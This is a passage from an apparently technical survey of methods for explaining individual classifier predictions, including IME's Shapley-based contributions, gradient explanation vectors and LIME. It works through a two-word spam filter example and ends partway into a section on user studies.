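The gain was larger on the cricket task, where the explanations showed a contribution of 0 for humidity and length in every example, so a student could see which column to use. The chirp rate was a linear function of temperature, and when a model's features do not interact, one-at-a-time scores and IME's contributions are the same. The cricket result therefore supports showing people contributions but gives no reason to prefer IME to EXPLAIN.

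### Do the contributions reveal a feature's influence?

Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded in 2010 that IME's properties guarantee that, whatever the classifier has learned, "the generated contributions will reveal the influence of feature values". The axioms support part of this claim. A feature that never affects the output always gets a contribution of 0, and IME avoids EXPLAIN's mistake on the two-word filter. But the axioms determine only how to divide Δ among the features, not how to define Δ, and different definitions give different contributions.

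The 2013 version of IME allows any distribution in which the features are independent, instead of requiring every value to be equally likely. If "prize" and "wire" each occur in 2% of messages, the filter's average output falls from 75% to about 4%, and the contribution of each word in the message (1,1) rises from 0.125 to 0.48. Both the old and new contributions satisfy all four axioms for the same filter and message.

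The sampling analysis proves that, with enough queries, the estimate will be close to the exact contribution. But the exact contribution is itself an average over artificial inputs, many of which can be unrealistic. If a filter looked for 1,000 words and each was equally likely to be present or absent, a typical random message would contain about 500 of them. Using realistic word frequencies would help, but it wouldn't account for features that depend on each other. Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, state that the sampling algorithm assumes independent features.

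Suppose real messages contain either both "prize" and "wire" or neither. A filter that requires at least one of the words, one that requires both, and one that looks only for "prize" would then treat all real mail identically. With equally likely values, IME's contributions for "prize" and "wire" in the message (1,1) are 1/8 and 1/8 for the first filter, 3/8 and 3/8 for the second, and 1/2 and 0 for the third. They differ only because IME also uses the filters' outputs on messages containing just one of the words, which never occur in real mail.

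Unrealistic inputs can still be informative. In one test in the 2013 paper, two of the five features were exact copies of others. IME's explanation of a neural network gave credit to the copies as well as the originals, while its explanation of a group of decision trees gave credit to only one feature in each pair. Štrumbelj and Kononenko took this as a sign of what each model had learned. Queries can reveal which feature in a pair a model uses only if the two have different values, which never happened in the data. A developer who wants to know how a model is built may want unrealistic inputs, while someone who wants to know how it treats real cases may not. Researchers still disagree about how to handle dependent features, and the question comes up again with Kernel SHAP.

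A feature can have a contribution of 0 and still influence the prediction, even when every input is realistic. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found small classifiers in which the exact contributions conflict with the sufficient conditions for a prediction. In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that such conflicts can occur with arbitrarily many features. They used the same equal weights as IME did in 2010.

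One of their examples can be read as a spam filter that looks for "wire" in messages with an attachment and for "prize" in messages without one. For a message with both words and an attachment, IME gives 3/8 to "wire", 1/8 to "prize" and 0 to the attachment, although the attachment determines which word counts. The attachment gets 0 because its effects cancel out when IME averages over all orders in which the feature values can become known. If only "wire" is known to be present, learning about the attachment raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, but if only "prize" is known to be present, it lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2.

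A feature can also have a large contribution without being needed to explain the prediction. In another example from Huang and Marques-Silva, the output is 1 only if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the first three is 0. When all four features are 1, the output is 0, and the values of the first three are enough to guarantee it. Yet the fourth feature has the largest contribution, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Huang and Marques-Silva consider this misleading because the fourth feature is not needed either to keep the prediction or to change it. But the fourth feature does affect the average output, since the output can never be 1 without it, and IME's contributions are meant to reflect effects on the average. The example shows that a feature with a large contribution need not belong to any minimal sufficient condition, but it does not show how often this happens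 in classifiers that people use.

IME's contributions can also fail to show what would happen if a feature changed slightly. With a single numerical feature, the contribution is f(x) minus the average of f. A classifier whose output is rising at x can have the same f(x) and the same average as one whose output is falling there, so both get the same contribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result for every method whose contributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction and which treats features separately when they do not interact. IME meets both conditions. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of such a method may do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to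 know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For very small changes, they consider it more reliable to use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at the instance itself.

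## Explanation vectors: the gradient of an imitation classifier

EXPLAIN and IME measure how a prediction changes when feature values are treated as unknown. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) instead measured how the prediction changes when the values move slightly. They called the result an explanation vector, which contains one number for each feature. If the classifier outputs a smooth probability, the vector is the gradient of that probability at the instance. If the classifier outputs only categories, they build a second classifier that imitates the first and use its gradient.

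### The gradient as an explanation

Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to the positive class, such as "spam". The explanation vector for an instance x₀ is

∇p(x₀) = (∂p/∂x₁, …, ∂p/∂x_d) at x₀,

where each entry is the rate at which p changes as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. Suppose a model predicts heart disease, and for one patient the entry for age is 0.02 per year and the entry for weekly hours of exercise is −0.05 per hour. Near that patient's values, the predicted probability rises by about 2 percentage points per year of age and falls by about 5 points per extra hour of exercise. The vector as a whole points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest.

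The size of an entry depends on its feature's unit. Measuring age in decades instead of years would multiply its entry by ten without changing the model. Baehrens and colleagues rescaled the features in two of their three experiments, using the mean and variance of the training data.

For problems with several categories, the explanation vector is the gradient of the probability that the instance does not belong to its predicted category. A positive entry means that raising the corresponding feature makes the predicted category less likely.

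Computing the exact gradient requires the model's formula, which query access doesn't provide. Someone who can query the probabilities can approximate the gradient by raising each feature a little and dividing the change in output by the size of the step. This fails when the classifier returns only a category, because a tiny step almost never changes the category.

### Imitating a classifier that returns only categories

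One such classifier is the support vector machine (SVM), which computes a score and uses its sign to choose between two categories. The score is not a probability. In a common type of SVM, it approaches zero away from the training data, so Baehrens and colleagues warn that its gradient there can point the wrong way.

They therefore imitate the classifier, g, with a Parzen window classifier. In this kind of classifier, every training input votes for its own category, and its vote counts for less the further it is from the input in question. The imitation's probability for category c is

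p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over the training inputs that g puts in c, divided by Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all training inputs,

where k(z) = exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²)) and ‖z‖ is the length of z. The setting σ is the window width. With a small σ, only the closest inputs have much say, while with a large σ distant inputs count almost as much as close ones. As in TREPAN, the labels come from the classifier, which can also label extra generated inputs.

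The formula for the imitation's gradient can be rearranged as

∇p̂(c | x) = p̂(1 − p̂)/σ² × (m_c − m_other),

where m_c is the average position of the training inputs in category c, weighted by k, and m_other is the same average for the remaining inputs. The vector thus points from nearby inputs in other categories towards nearby inputs in category c. The factor p̂(1 − p̂) makes it short wherever the imitation is confident.

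To choose σ, Baehrens and colleagues minimise the number of test inputs on which the imitation and the classifier give different categories:

σ̂ = the σ with the fewest zⱼ such that ĝ(zⱼ) ≠ g(zⱼ),

where ĝ(z) is the category with the highest p̂. The rule maximises fidelity on the test inputs, but it compares only categories, while the explanation is a gradient.

The first experiment used four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers. A classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species, *setosa* and *virginica*. The explanation vectors showed that *setosa* flowers differed from *versicolor* by having smaller petals, and *virginica* flowers by having larger ones. A single weight for petal size across the whole data set could not express both differences.

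### Handwritten digits

In the second experiment, an SVM distinguished handwritten 2s from 8s in 16-by-16-pixel images. Baehrens and colleagues trained it on 100 images and tested it on another 100, of which it misclassified 5%. The imitation classifier's labels differed from the SVM's on 2% of the test images, which they considered a good fit.

To see what the vectors meant, the researchers changed each digit in equal steps along its explanation vector, towards the other category. Some of the 2s gained the missing strokes of an 8. One training image labelled "2" was really a dash included by mistake, but its vector still showed which strokes to add and remove. The 8s were harder to turn into 2s, and the researchers thought this was probably because some lay deep among other 8s. The vectors were also less clear on test images than on training images.

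These pictures are weak evidence that the vectors describe the SVM. Baehrens and colleagues did not count how often the SVM's prediction changed as the images were altered, though they could easily have checked this by querying it. The 2% figure covers only the categories of real digits, not the altered images or the direction of the gradient.

### Substructures that cause mutations

The largest experiment concerned mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to cause mutations in DNA, which drug developers need to avoid. Baehrens and colleagues had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds. They described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures and trained a model on 2,000 of the compounds. When given one mutagenic and one non-mutagenic compound chosen at random from the other 4,512, the model assigned the mutagenic one a higher probability of being mutagenic 84% of the time.

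The model was a Gaussian process classifier, whose predicted probability has a gradient that can be calculated from a formula. The study therefore used the model's own gradients as explanations, without an imitation classifier.

Chemists already knew of substructures that make compounds mutagenic, called toxicophores, and of others that counteract them. Nine of the ten known toxicophores in the feature set had mostly positive gradients across the test compounds, and all five counteracting substructures had mostly negative ones. When Baehrens and colleagues ranked the 142 features by average gradient, the nine toxicophores were near the top and the counteracting substructures had an average rank of 138. The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st because the training set had too few compounds containing it for the model to learn its effect.

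Epoxides, a group of toxicophores, had positive gradients in almost all non-steroids that contained them, but gradients just below zero in almost all steroids that did. Researchers had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. The model had evidently learned this local exception, which an average over all compounds would have hidden.

The study shows that gradients can reveal what a model has learned, including exceptions, but it does not test the imitation method, the part that needs only query access. Even an exact gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, whereas a chemist can add only whole substructures. Baehrens and colleagues wrote that adding toxicophores to the test compounds would raise the predicted probability, but a positive gradient does not guarantee that adding a whole one will do so. They could have checked by increasing each compound's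 toxicophore count by one and querying the model again.

### Two imitations of the two-word filter

The two-word filter has no gradient, because a word is either present or absent and the output is either 0 or 1. A Parzen window imitation does have one, since its formula also works for values between 0 and 1. Suppose the training inputs are the four possible messages, once each. At (1,1), the gradient of the imitation's probability of "flagged" is the same for both words:

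s²(1 − s)/σ², where s = 1/(1 + e^(1/(2σ²))).

The next table compares two window widths.

| | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "flagged" for (1,1) | 0.93 | 0.9999999 |
| Probability of "flagged" for (1,0) and (0,1) | 0.81 | 0.9997 |
| Probability of "flagged" for (0,0) | 0.46 | 0.0007 |
| Gradient for each word at (1,1) | 0.105 | 0.0000018 |

Both imitations reproduce all four labels at a threshold of 0.5, so both have a fidelity of 100%. But the gradient with the wider window is more than 50,000 times as large as the gradient with the narrower one, so the words appear to matter only with the wider window. The rule for choosing σ does not favor either width, because every width below about 0.75 reproduces all four labels.

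The choice of training inputs can even change which word looks more important. Suppose the training set has one message with both words, nine with only "prize", one with only "wire" and five with neither. At σ = 0.7 the imitation still classifies all four kinds of message correctly, but the gradient at (1,1) is 0.20 for "prize" and 0.07 for "wire". The filter treats the two words identically, so the difference comes entirely from how often each word appeared alone in the training set.

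Baehrens and colleagues point out that if two classifiers agree on all labels, the imitation method gives them the same explanations. This holds when the inputs and width are fixed, and it is reasonable if only the labels need explaining. But two classifiers with the same labels can have very different gradients of their own. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-category classifier there is another that gives every input the same label, but whose score has almost any chosen gradient, except close to the boundary between the categories. The proof takes an unrelated function with the desired gradient and shifts it by a constant in each region so that its sign matches the label, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

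Real models differ in this way too. On a credit-risk data set, Black and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. The problem also occurs with explanations other than gradients. Thackshanaramana's *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 24 data sets. In 35% of cases, the two models' SHAP explanations ranked the features substantially differently.

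### Where the gradient is zero

Baehrens and colleagues discuss a case with three clusters of points in a horizontal row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different category from the outer two. The probability of the middle cluster's category peaks at that cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero. The explanation vector therefore gives no weight to horizontal position, even though it is the only thing that matters for the classification.

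They address this by using second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. These form a matrix called the Hessian, and its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which the probability of leaving the category grows fastest. In the example this is the horizontal direction. The Hessian cannot show whether to move left or right, because both lead out of the category.

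The remedy fails if the probability is flat around the instance, since the second derivatives are then zero as well. The narrow imitation of the two-word filter is nearly flat around (1,1), where all its second derivatives are smaller than 0.00003 in absolute value.

For flat regions, Baehrens and colleagues suggested a wider window, which takes in inputs from across the boundary. They tried three widths on an SVM with two features. The width that best matched the SVM's labels, 0.00069, gave useful vectors at the boundary but zero vectors inside each category. A width of 0.1 gave vectors that pointed towards the boundary from inside as well. They considered this more useful in practice but had no rule for finding such a width. At a width of 1.0, some vectors pointed the wrong way.

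Flat regions cause problems even when the exact gradient is available. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but at x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034 because the curve has levelled off. This small gradient correctly describes the effect of a slight change in x, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the output is high. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) similarly notes that a gradient shows what would make an image more or less like a car, rather than what makes it a car.

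Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), is one response. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the instance, then multiplies each feature's average by how much that feature changes along the line. The resulting scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs. On the imitations of the two-word filter, with the empty message as the reference input, each word gets 0.24 at σ = 0.7 and 0.50 at σ = 0.25. The width still affects the scores, but neither word appears irrelevant. But someone has to choose the reference input, and a different choice can give different scores.

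### The difficulty of imitating a whole classifier

Baehrens and colleagues warned that an imitation classifier must be built carefully in high dimensions. Each of their digit images has 256 pixels, and they trained the imitation on only 100 images. In that many dimensions, an instance may have hardly any close neighbours, in which case its gradient depends on images that look quite different from it.

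Ribeiro and colleagues, who used explanation vectors as a baseline when they tested LIME, objected that the method approximates the whole classifier, which makes it hard to stay accurate around each instance. For example, it uses a single window width, σ, everywhere, although a region where the categories alternate over short distances needs a narrow window and a sparse region needs a wide one.

The imitation is partly local, because training inputs near the instance have the most weight. The method also allows the user to generate extra inputs around the instance and have the classifier label them, but Baehrens and colleagues did not do this in their experiments.

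Ribeiro and colleagues also objected that gradients are hard to interpret when a prediction is confident, because they are then close to zero. Their other objection was that an explanation vector has an entry for every feature, so for text it may contain thousands of numbers, too many for a person to take in.

One can also estimate a gradient from queries without an imitation classifier. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) adds random noise to copies of the instance and queries the black box on each copy. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, multiplying each output by its noise, dividing by σ² and averaging gives an estimate of the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. Every query samples the neighbourhood of the instance, though the user still has to choose its width. Gradients averaged in this way are closely related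 to LIME's coefficients.

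## LIME: fitting a weighted linear model around one prediction

LIME imitates the classifier only around one instance, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had imitated the whole classifier. It removes parts of the instance at random, queries the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies most like the instance more heavily. The coefficients of the sum are the explanation. In an example from *LIME*, a blog post of April 2016, a classifier assigns a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gives the words "Host" and "NNTP" coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

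### Words and image patches as components

LIME's explanations use an interpretable representation, a set of components that are each either present or absent. For text, the components are the distinct words of the instance, and for images they are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. This representation can differ from the one the classifier uses. Many text classifiers convert each word into a long list of numbers, called a word embedding, and an image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel.

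In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, x is the instance as the classifier receives it, and x′ is its interpretable version, a list of 1s and 0s with one entry per component. A perturbation z′ changes some of the 1s to 0s. LIME then converts z′ back into an input z that the classifier accepts. For the sentence "I hate this movie", it deletes the words marked 0 and queries the classifier on texts such as "I hate movie" and "I movie". If the classifier uses embeddings, it computes them from the shortened text, but the explanation is still in terms of words.

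LIME explains image classifications the same way. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an article by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), uses a photograph of a tree frog as its example. LIME divides the photograph into patches, turns random selections of them grey, and records the classifier's probability of "tree frog" for each altered picture. It then shows the user the patches with the highest positive coefficients and greys out the rest. The classifier's second guess was "pool table", and a separate explanation for that label highlighted the frog's eyes and hands, which look a little like billiard balls.

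LIME deletes words but never adds any, so a text explanation can mention only words that are in the instance. It cannot show that a message passed the filter because "wire" was missing, whereas IME gives the absence of a word its own contribution. By default, the software deletes every occurrence of a word together. Users can have it treat each position separately, which the LIME package's documentation recommends only for classifiers that take word order into account.

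### The objective

LIME's explanation of x is the solution to

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the classifier's output for the category of interest, either a probability or 1 or 0.
- G is a family of models simple enough for people to read, and g is one member of it.
- π_x(z) is the weight of perturbation z, which is larger the closer z is to x.
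- L(f, g, π_x) measures how badly g matches f on the perturbations, taking the weights into account.
- Ω(g) measures how complex g is, for example by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a weighted sum.

"Argmin" means the g for which the total is smallest. The framework allows many kinds of surrogate, including decision trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues used only linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, which add up the coefficients of the components that are present. Their L is the weighted squared error,

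L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over all the perturbations queried.

"Why Should I Trust You?" sets the complexity penalty Ω to zero if the explanation model g uses at most K components and to infinity if it uses more, so no improvement in fit can justify exceeding K. A larger K can give a closer fit, but the explanation takes longer to read. The paper keeps K constant within each experiment and leaves other values to future work.

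### Drawing and weighting the perturbations

To create a perturbation, LIME first picks at random how many of the instance's components to draw, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. Some perturbations are therefore nearly complete copies of the instance and others have lost almost everything. The weight of each is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance for images. A perturbation at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. The kernel width works like the window width in Baehrens and colleagues' imitation classifier.

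The neighbourhood that LIME describes depends on how LIME draws perturbations as well as how it weights them, because a weight has no effect on a perturbation that LIME never draws. The released text software chooses the number of words to delete uniformly from 1 to the total, according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021). For a message of 20 distinct words, one perturbation in 20 is missing exactly one word. The image software instead switches each patch off with probability one half, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). With 20 patches, only about one perturbation in 52,000 is missing exactly one patch.

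In one example, the software divides an image into 72 patches. By default it queries the classifier with 1,000 altered versions of the image, and the chance that even one of them keeps at least three-quarters of its patches is about 1%. LIME's explanation of such an image is therefore based almost entirely on pictures with large parts missing.

### Choosing K components

Finding the best K components by trying every combination is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose even 10 words out of 100. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a two-step approximation they call K-Lasso.

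The first step is a Lasso regression, which adds the penalty λ Σ |w_j| to the squared error. When λ is very large, every coefficient is zero. As λ falls, components gain non-zero coefficients, usually one at a time, and LIME stops when K components have them. The second step discards the Lasso coefficients, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and fits new ones for those K components by weighted least squares.

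The released software uses Lasso only if the user selects it. By default, if the user asks for six components or fewer, it adds them one at a time. For more than six, it fits all the components and keeps those with the largest coefficients. It then calculates the final coefficients by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on their squares. Mardaoui and Garreau found that this penalty makes little difference with the default 5,000 samples and a text of a few dozen distinct words.

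LIME's running time depends on the number of perturbations and the time per query, but not on the size of the data set. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took them about 10 minutes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, also timed LIME on a version of Inception and found that the time rose in proportion to the number of queries. In their tests, 20 seconds was enough for only about 100 queries, and three runs of that size gave noticeably different explanations.

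### The two-word filter

Suppose LIME explains the message (1,1) and queries all four versions of it equally often. Let the squared distance be the number of words removed. The original message then has weight 1, each message with one word missing has weight a = exp(−1/σ²), and the empty message has weight a². With both words kept in the explanation, the surrogate is

g = b + w₁ × (1 if "prize" is present) + w₂ × (1 if "wire" is present).

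The constant b, called the intercept, is the surrogate's output for the empty message. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula for g has no intercept, but the software fits one.

The filter treats the two words identically, so both have the same coefficient, w. The weighted squared error is

(1 − b − 2w)² + 2a(1 − b − w)² + a²b²,

which is smallest when w = a/(1 + a) and b = 1/(1 + a)². The surrogate's value at the original message is b + 2w = 1 + (a/(1 + a))².

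"Prize" makes a difference only in messages without "wire", and the coefficient equals those messages' share of the total weight, a/(1 + a). The next table shows how the surrogate changes with the kernel width.

| a | Kernel width σ | Coefficient of each word | Surrogate at (1,1) | Surrogate at (1,0) and (0,1) | Surrogate at (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
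| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Filter's own output | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When all perturbations count equally, each word gets a coefficient of 1/2 and the surrogate gives the original message a "probability" of 1.25, because a weighted sum isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. Subtracting the coefficients from the filter's output, as in the atheism example, also gives mixed results. Removing both words correctly gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Removing one gives 0.5, although the filter would still flag the message.

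As the kernel narrows, the surrogate's value at the message approaches the correct value of 1, but both coefficients approach zero, which removes the information the reader wanted. In the limit, both words get 0, as they do from EXPLAIN.

The coefficients also depend on whether the surrogate has an intercept. Without one, its output for the empty message must be 0, and each coefficient becomes (1 + a)/(2 + a). This is 2/3 at a = 1 and falls toward 1/2 as a approaches 0, so the words no longer appear irrelevant under a narrow kernel.

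If the message contains only "prize", LIME has one word to remove. The filter outputs 1 with the word and 0 without it, so the surrogate fits perfectly and the coefficient is 1 at any kernel width. Adding "wire" doesn't change the filter's decision, but it reduces the coefficient of "prize" from 1 to at most 1/2.

### Default settings for text, images and tables

The released software also explains classifiers of tabular data, such as patient records. Its formula for the weights is exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width, so its ν corresponds to σ/√2 in the original paper. The table below compares the default settings for the three kinds of data. The last two rows are calculated from the formula, and d is the number of features in the tabular data.

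| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | a distinct word | a patch | a feature's category or range |
| Change | delete the word | fill the patch with its average colour | draw a new value |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width ν | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75√d |
| Number of queries | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight with half the components changed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
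| Weight with all components changed | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

These settings change the calculation for the two-word filter. The text software deletes either one word or two, with equal probability, so about 2,500 of its 5,000 perturbations are empty messages. These are the only ones the filter does not flag, but each has a weight of only 0.0003, so all 2,500 together have less weight than the original message.

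For images, LIME by default fills a patch with its average colour, which barely changes a patch that is already uniform, such as clear sky. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that LIME can give such a patch a coefficient near zero even when the patch is important to the prediction. Users can choose a fixed replacement colour instead.

### How the software handles tables of numbers

To create yes-or-no components from numerical features such as age, the software divides each feature into ranges, as EXPLAIN does. This step is called discretisation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure:

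1. For each feature, find the three values that divide the training data into four equal groups, or quartiles, and record the mean and standard deviation within each group.
2. For each perturbation and each feature, pick one of the four ranges at random.
3. Draw a value within that range from a normal distribution cut off at the range's ends, using the recorded mean and standard deviation.
4. Query the classifier on the resulting values.
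5. Set each component to 1 if the new value is in the same range as the instance's value, and to 0 otherwise.
6. Weight each perturbation by exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features that fall in a different range, and fit the surrogate to the components.

For features that are already categorical, such as occupation, the software draws values according to their frequency in the training data. The component is 1 if the drawn value matches the instance's.

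Suppose the quartiles of income in a lender's data are 20,000, 30,000 and 45,000, and an applicant earns 44,000. The explanation might give a coefficient of 0.12 to "income between 30,000 and 45,000". This coefficient compares incomes inside the range with incomes outside it, and does not show what would happen if the applicant earned slightly more. LIME treats a perturbation with an income of 31,000 as unchanged, and treats incomes of 46,000 and 400,000 as changed and equally distant from the applicant's.

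The table version is also much less local than LIME's name suggests. A perturbation has a one in four chance of matching the instance's range on any one feature, so with ten features only about one in a million matches on all ten. The default kernel does little to correct for this, because even a perturbation that differs on every feature gets 41% of the instance's weight. Garreau and von Luxburg also note that the software draws each feature separately, so the perturbations lose the correlations in the training data, as they do in TREPAN and IME.

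If users turn discretisation off, the software draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution centred on its mean in the training data, unless they choose to centre it on the instance. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* calls the default centring problematic but notes one advantage. Sampling widely makes it more likely that some perturbations get a different prediction from the instance, and without such differences LIME would have nothing to learn from. The two-word filter under a narrow kernel illustrates the problem.

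Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested whether the weights alone could make LIME local. They scored how well each surrogate agreed with the classifier on new points drawn close to the instance, with 1 as a perfect score. Across five data sets, LIME's default width gave average scores of 0.64 to 0.89. Choosing the best narrower width for each data set raised four of the five averages, but only by 0.01 to 0.07. Their own method finds the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes and samples around that point instead of the instance. Its averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, so moving the samples helped more than reweighting them.

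### Submodular pick: choosing which explanations to show

Users learn little about a classifier as a whole from one explanation, and they don't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which selects a small number, B, of instances whose explanations together represent the model.

The procedure first explains every candidate instance and puts the absolute values of the coefficients in a table W, with one row per instance and one column per component. The importance of component j is

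I_j = √(Σ W_ij), summed over the instances i.

So a word that appears in many explanations has high importance, although the square root limits how much each further appearance adds. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the components that appear in at least one of them.

Suppose there are four flagged messages, every coefficient is 1, and the user will read two explanations:

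| Message | Words in its explanation |
|---|---|
| A | "prize", "wire" |
| B | "prize", "wire" |
| C | "prize", "free" |
| D | "invoice", "urgent" |

"Prize" has an importance of √3, or 1.73, "wire" has √2, or 1.41, and the other words have 1 each. The words in message A have a total importance of 3.15, the same as B and more than C or D, so the procedure can pick A first. After that, B adds nothing, C adds 1 for the word "free", and D adds 2 for two new words. The procedure therefore picks D next, and the user sees two explanations with no words in common.

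Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so the procedure repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more coverage to a set than it would to a subset of that set. The greedy procedure is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest coverage possible with B explanations.

This guarantee applies to the components that appear in LIME's explanations, whether or not those explanations are faithful. If a filter judged messages by their length, LIME would still explain each prediction with individual words, and the selected explanations could cover all of those words without revealing that the filter used length. Coverage also does not depend on the size of a component's coefficient once the component is in the set, so an explanation that gives "wire" a coefficient of 0.01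 covers it as fully as one that gives it 0.5.

By default, the software explains 1,000 randomly chosen instances and shows five. At 3 seconds per explanation, this takes 50 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues did not work out a version for images, because the importance formula relies on components that recur, as the word "prize" does across messages, and a patch in one photograph has no exact counterpart in another. They suggested comparing patches by features such as colour.

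### Limits that the LIME paper acknowledges

Ribeiro and colleagues noted that LIME can fail even with unlimited queries if the interpretable representation cannot express what the classifier does. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

The other failure occurs when the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the instance, so that no linear explanation may be faithful. For example, a filter might flag a message if it contains exactly one of the words "prize" and "wire". If the four possible combinations of these words being present or absent are weighted equally, the best linear surrogate gives both words a coefficient of 0 and outputs 1/2 for every message. The filter depends entirely on these two words, but a weighted sum cannot represent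 how the effect of each word depends on whether the other is present.

They proposed estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the perturbations and showing that estimate to the user. LIME could also use the estimate to choose between kinds of surrogate, such as a linear model and a decision tree, but they left this for later. The released software returns R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the "exactly one word" filter, R² is 0, so the user can tell that the explanation is useless.

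R² is harder to interpret for the original two-word filter. With LIME's weights, R² is 2a/(1 + 2a), which falls from 0.67 at a = 1 to 0.02 at a = 0.01. But the average weighted squared error, which LIME minimises, also falls, from 0.06 to 0.0001. Under the narrow kernel, almost all the weight is on flagged messages, so a surrogate that outputs nearly 1 everywhere has a tiny error but reproduces almost none of the variation in the filter's output. A user who saw only the error would think the explanation was excellent. Like any measure of fidelity, both numbers describe only the inputs tested, which here are the perturbations that LIME drew and weighted.

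Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with simulated users and with people, but left theoretical questions, such as how many samples it needs, to future work. The kernel width is still chosen largely by trial and error. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose it, and found a word whose coefficient changed from negative to positive as the width increased. Molnar's best advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense.

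## What the LIME experiments and later user studies found

Ribeiro and colleagues ran six experiments on LIME, and it did well in all of them. Three involved no human participants. One of these compared LIME's explanations with models simple enough to read, and the other two used simulated users that followed fixed rules. In the remaining three experiments, crowd workers or graduate students used explanations to judge or repair a classifier. Later researchers tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do and notice when something is wrong with it, and their results are much more mixed.

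### Recovering the words a model uses

In the experiments without people, classifiers sorted 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews into positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two readable models, a decision tree and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of words into a probability. They limited each model to at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words it had used. They then asked LIME for ten words per review and calculated recall, the share of the model's words that appeared in LIME's list.

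LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. A greedy baseline, which removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues say this is because changing one word often has no effect on a tree's output. EXPLAIN has the same weakness on the two-word filter.

They concluded that LIME's explanations were faithful to these models, but recall is a lenient measure. If a model used four words and LIME listed those four plus six others, recall would still be 100%. Recall also ignores the coefficients, so LIME would have perfect recall on the two-word filter even when a narrow kernel makes both coefficients close to zero.

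The test also requires knowing beforehand which features matter. A high score on models that use ten words is weak evidence of how well the method explains a random forest with 1,000 trees or an image network.

### Simulated users

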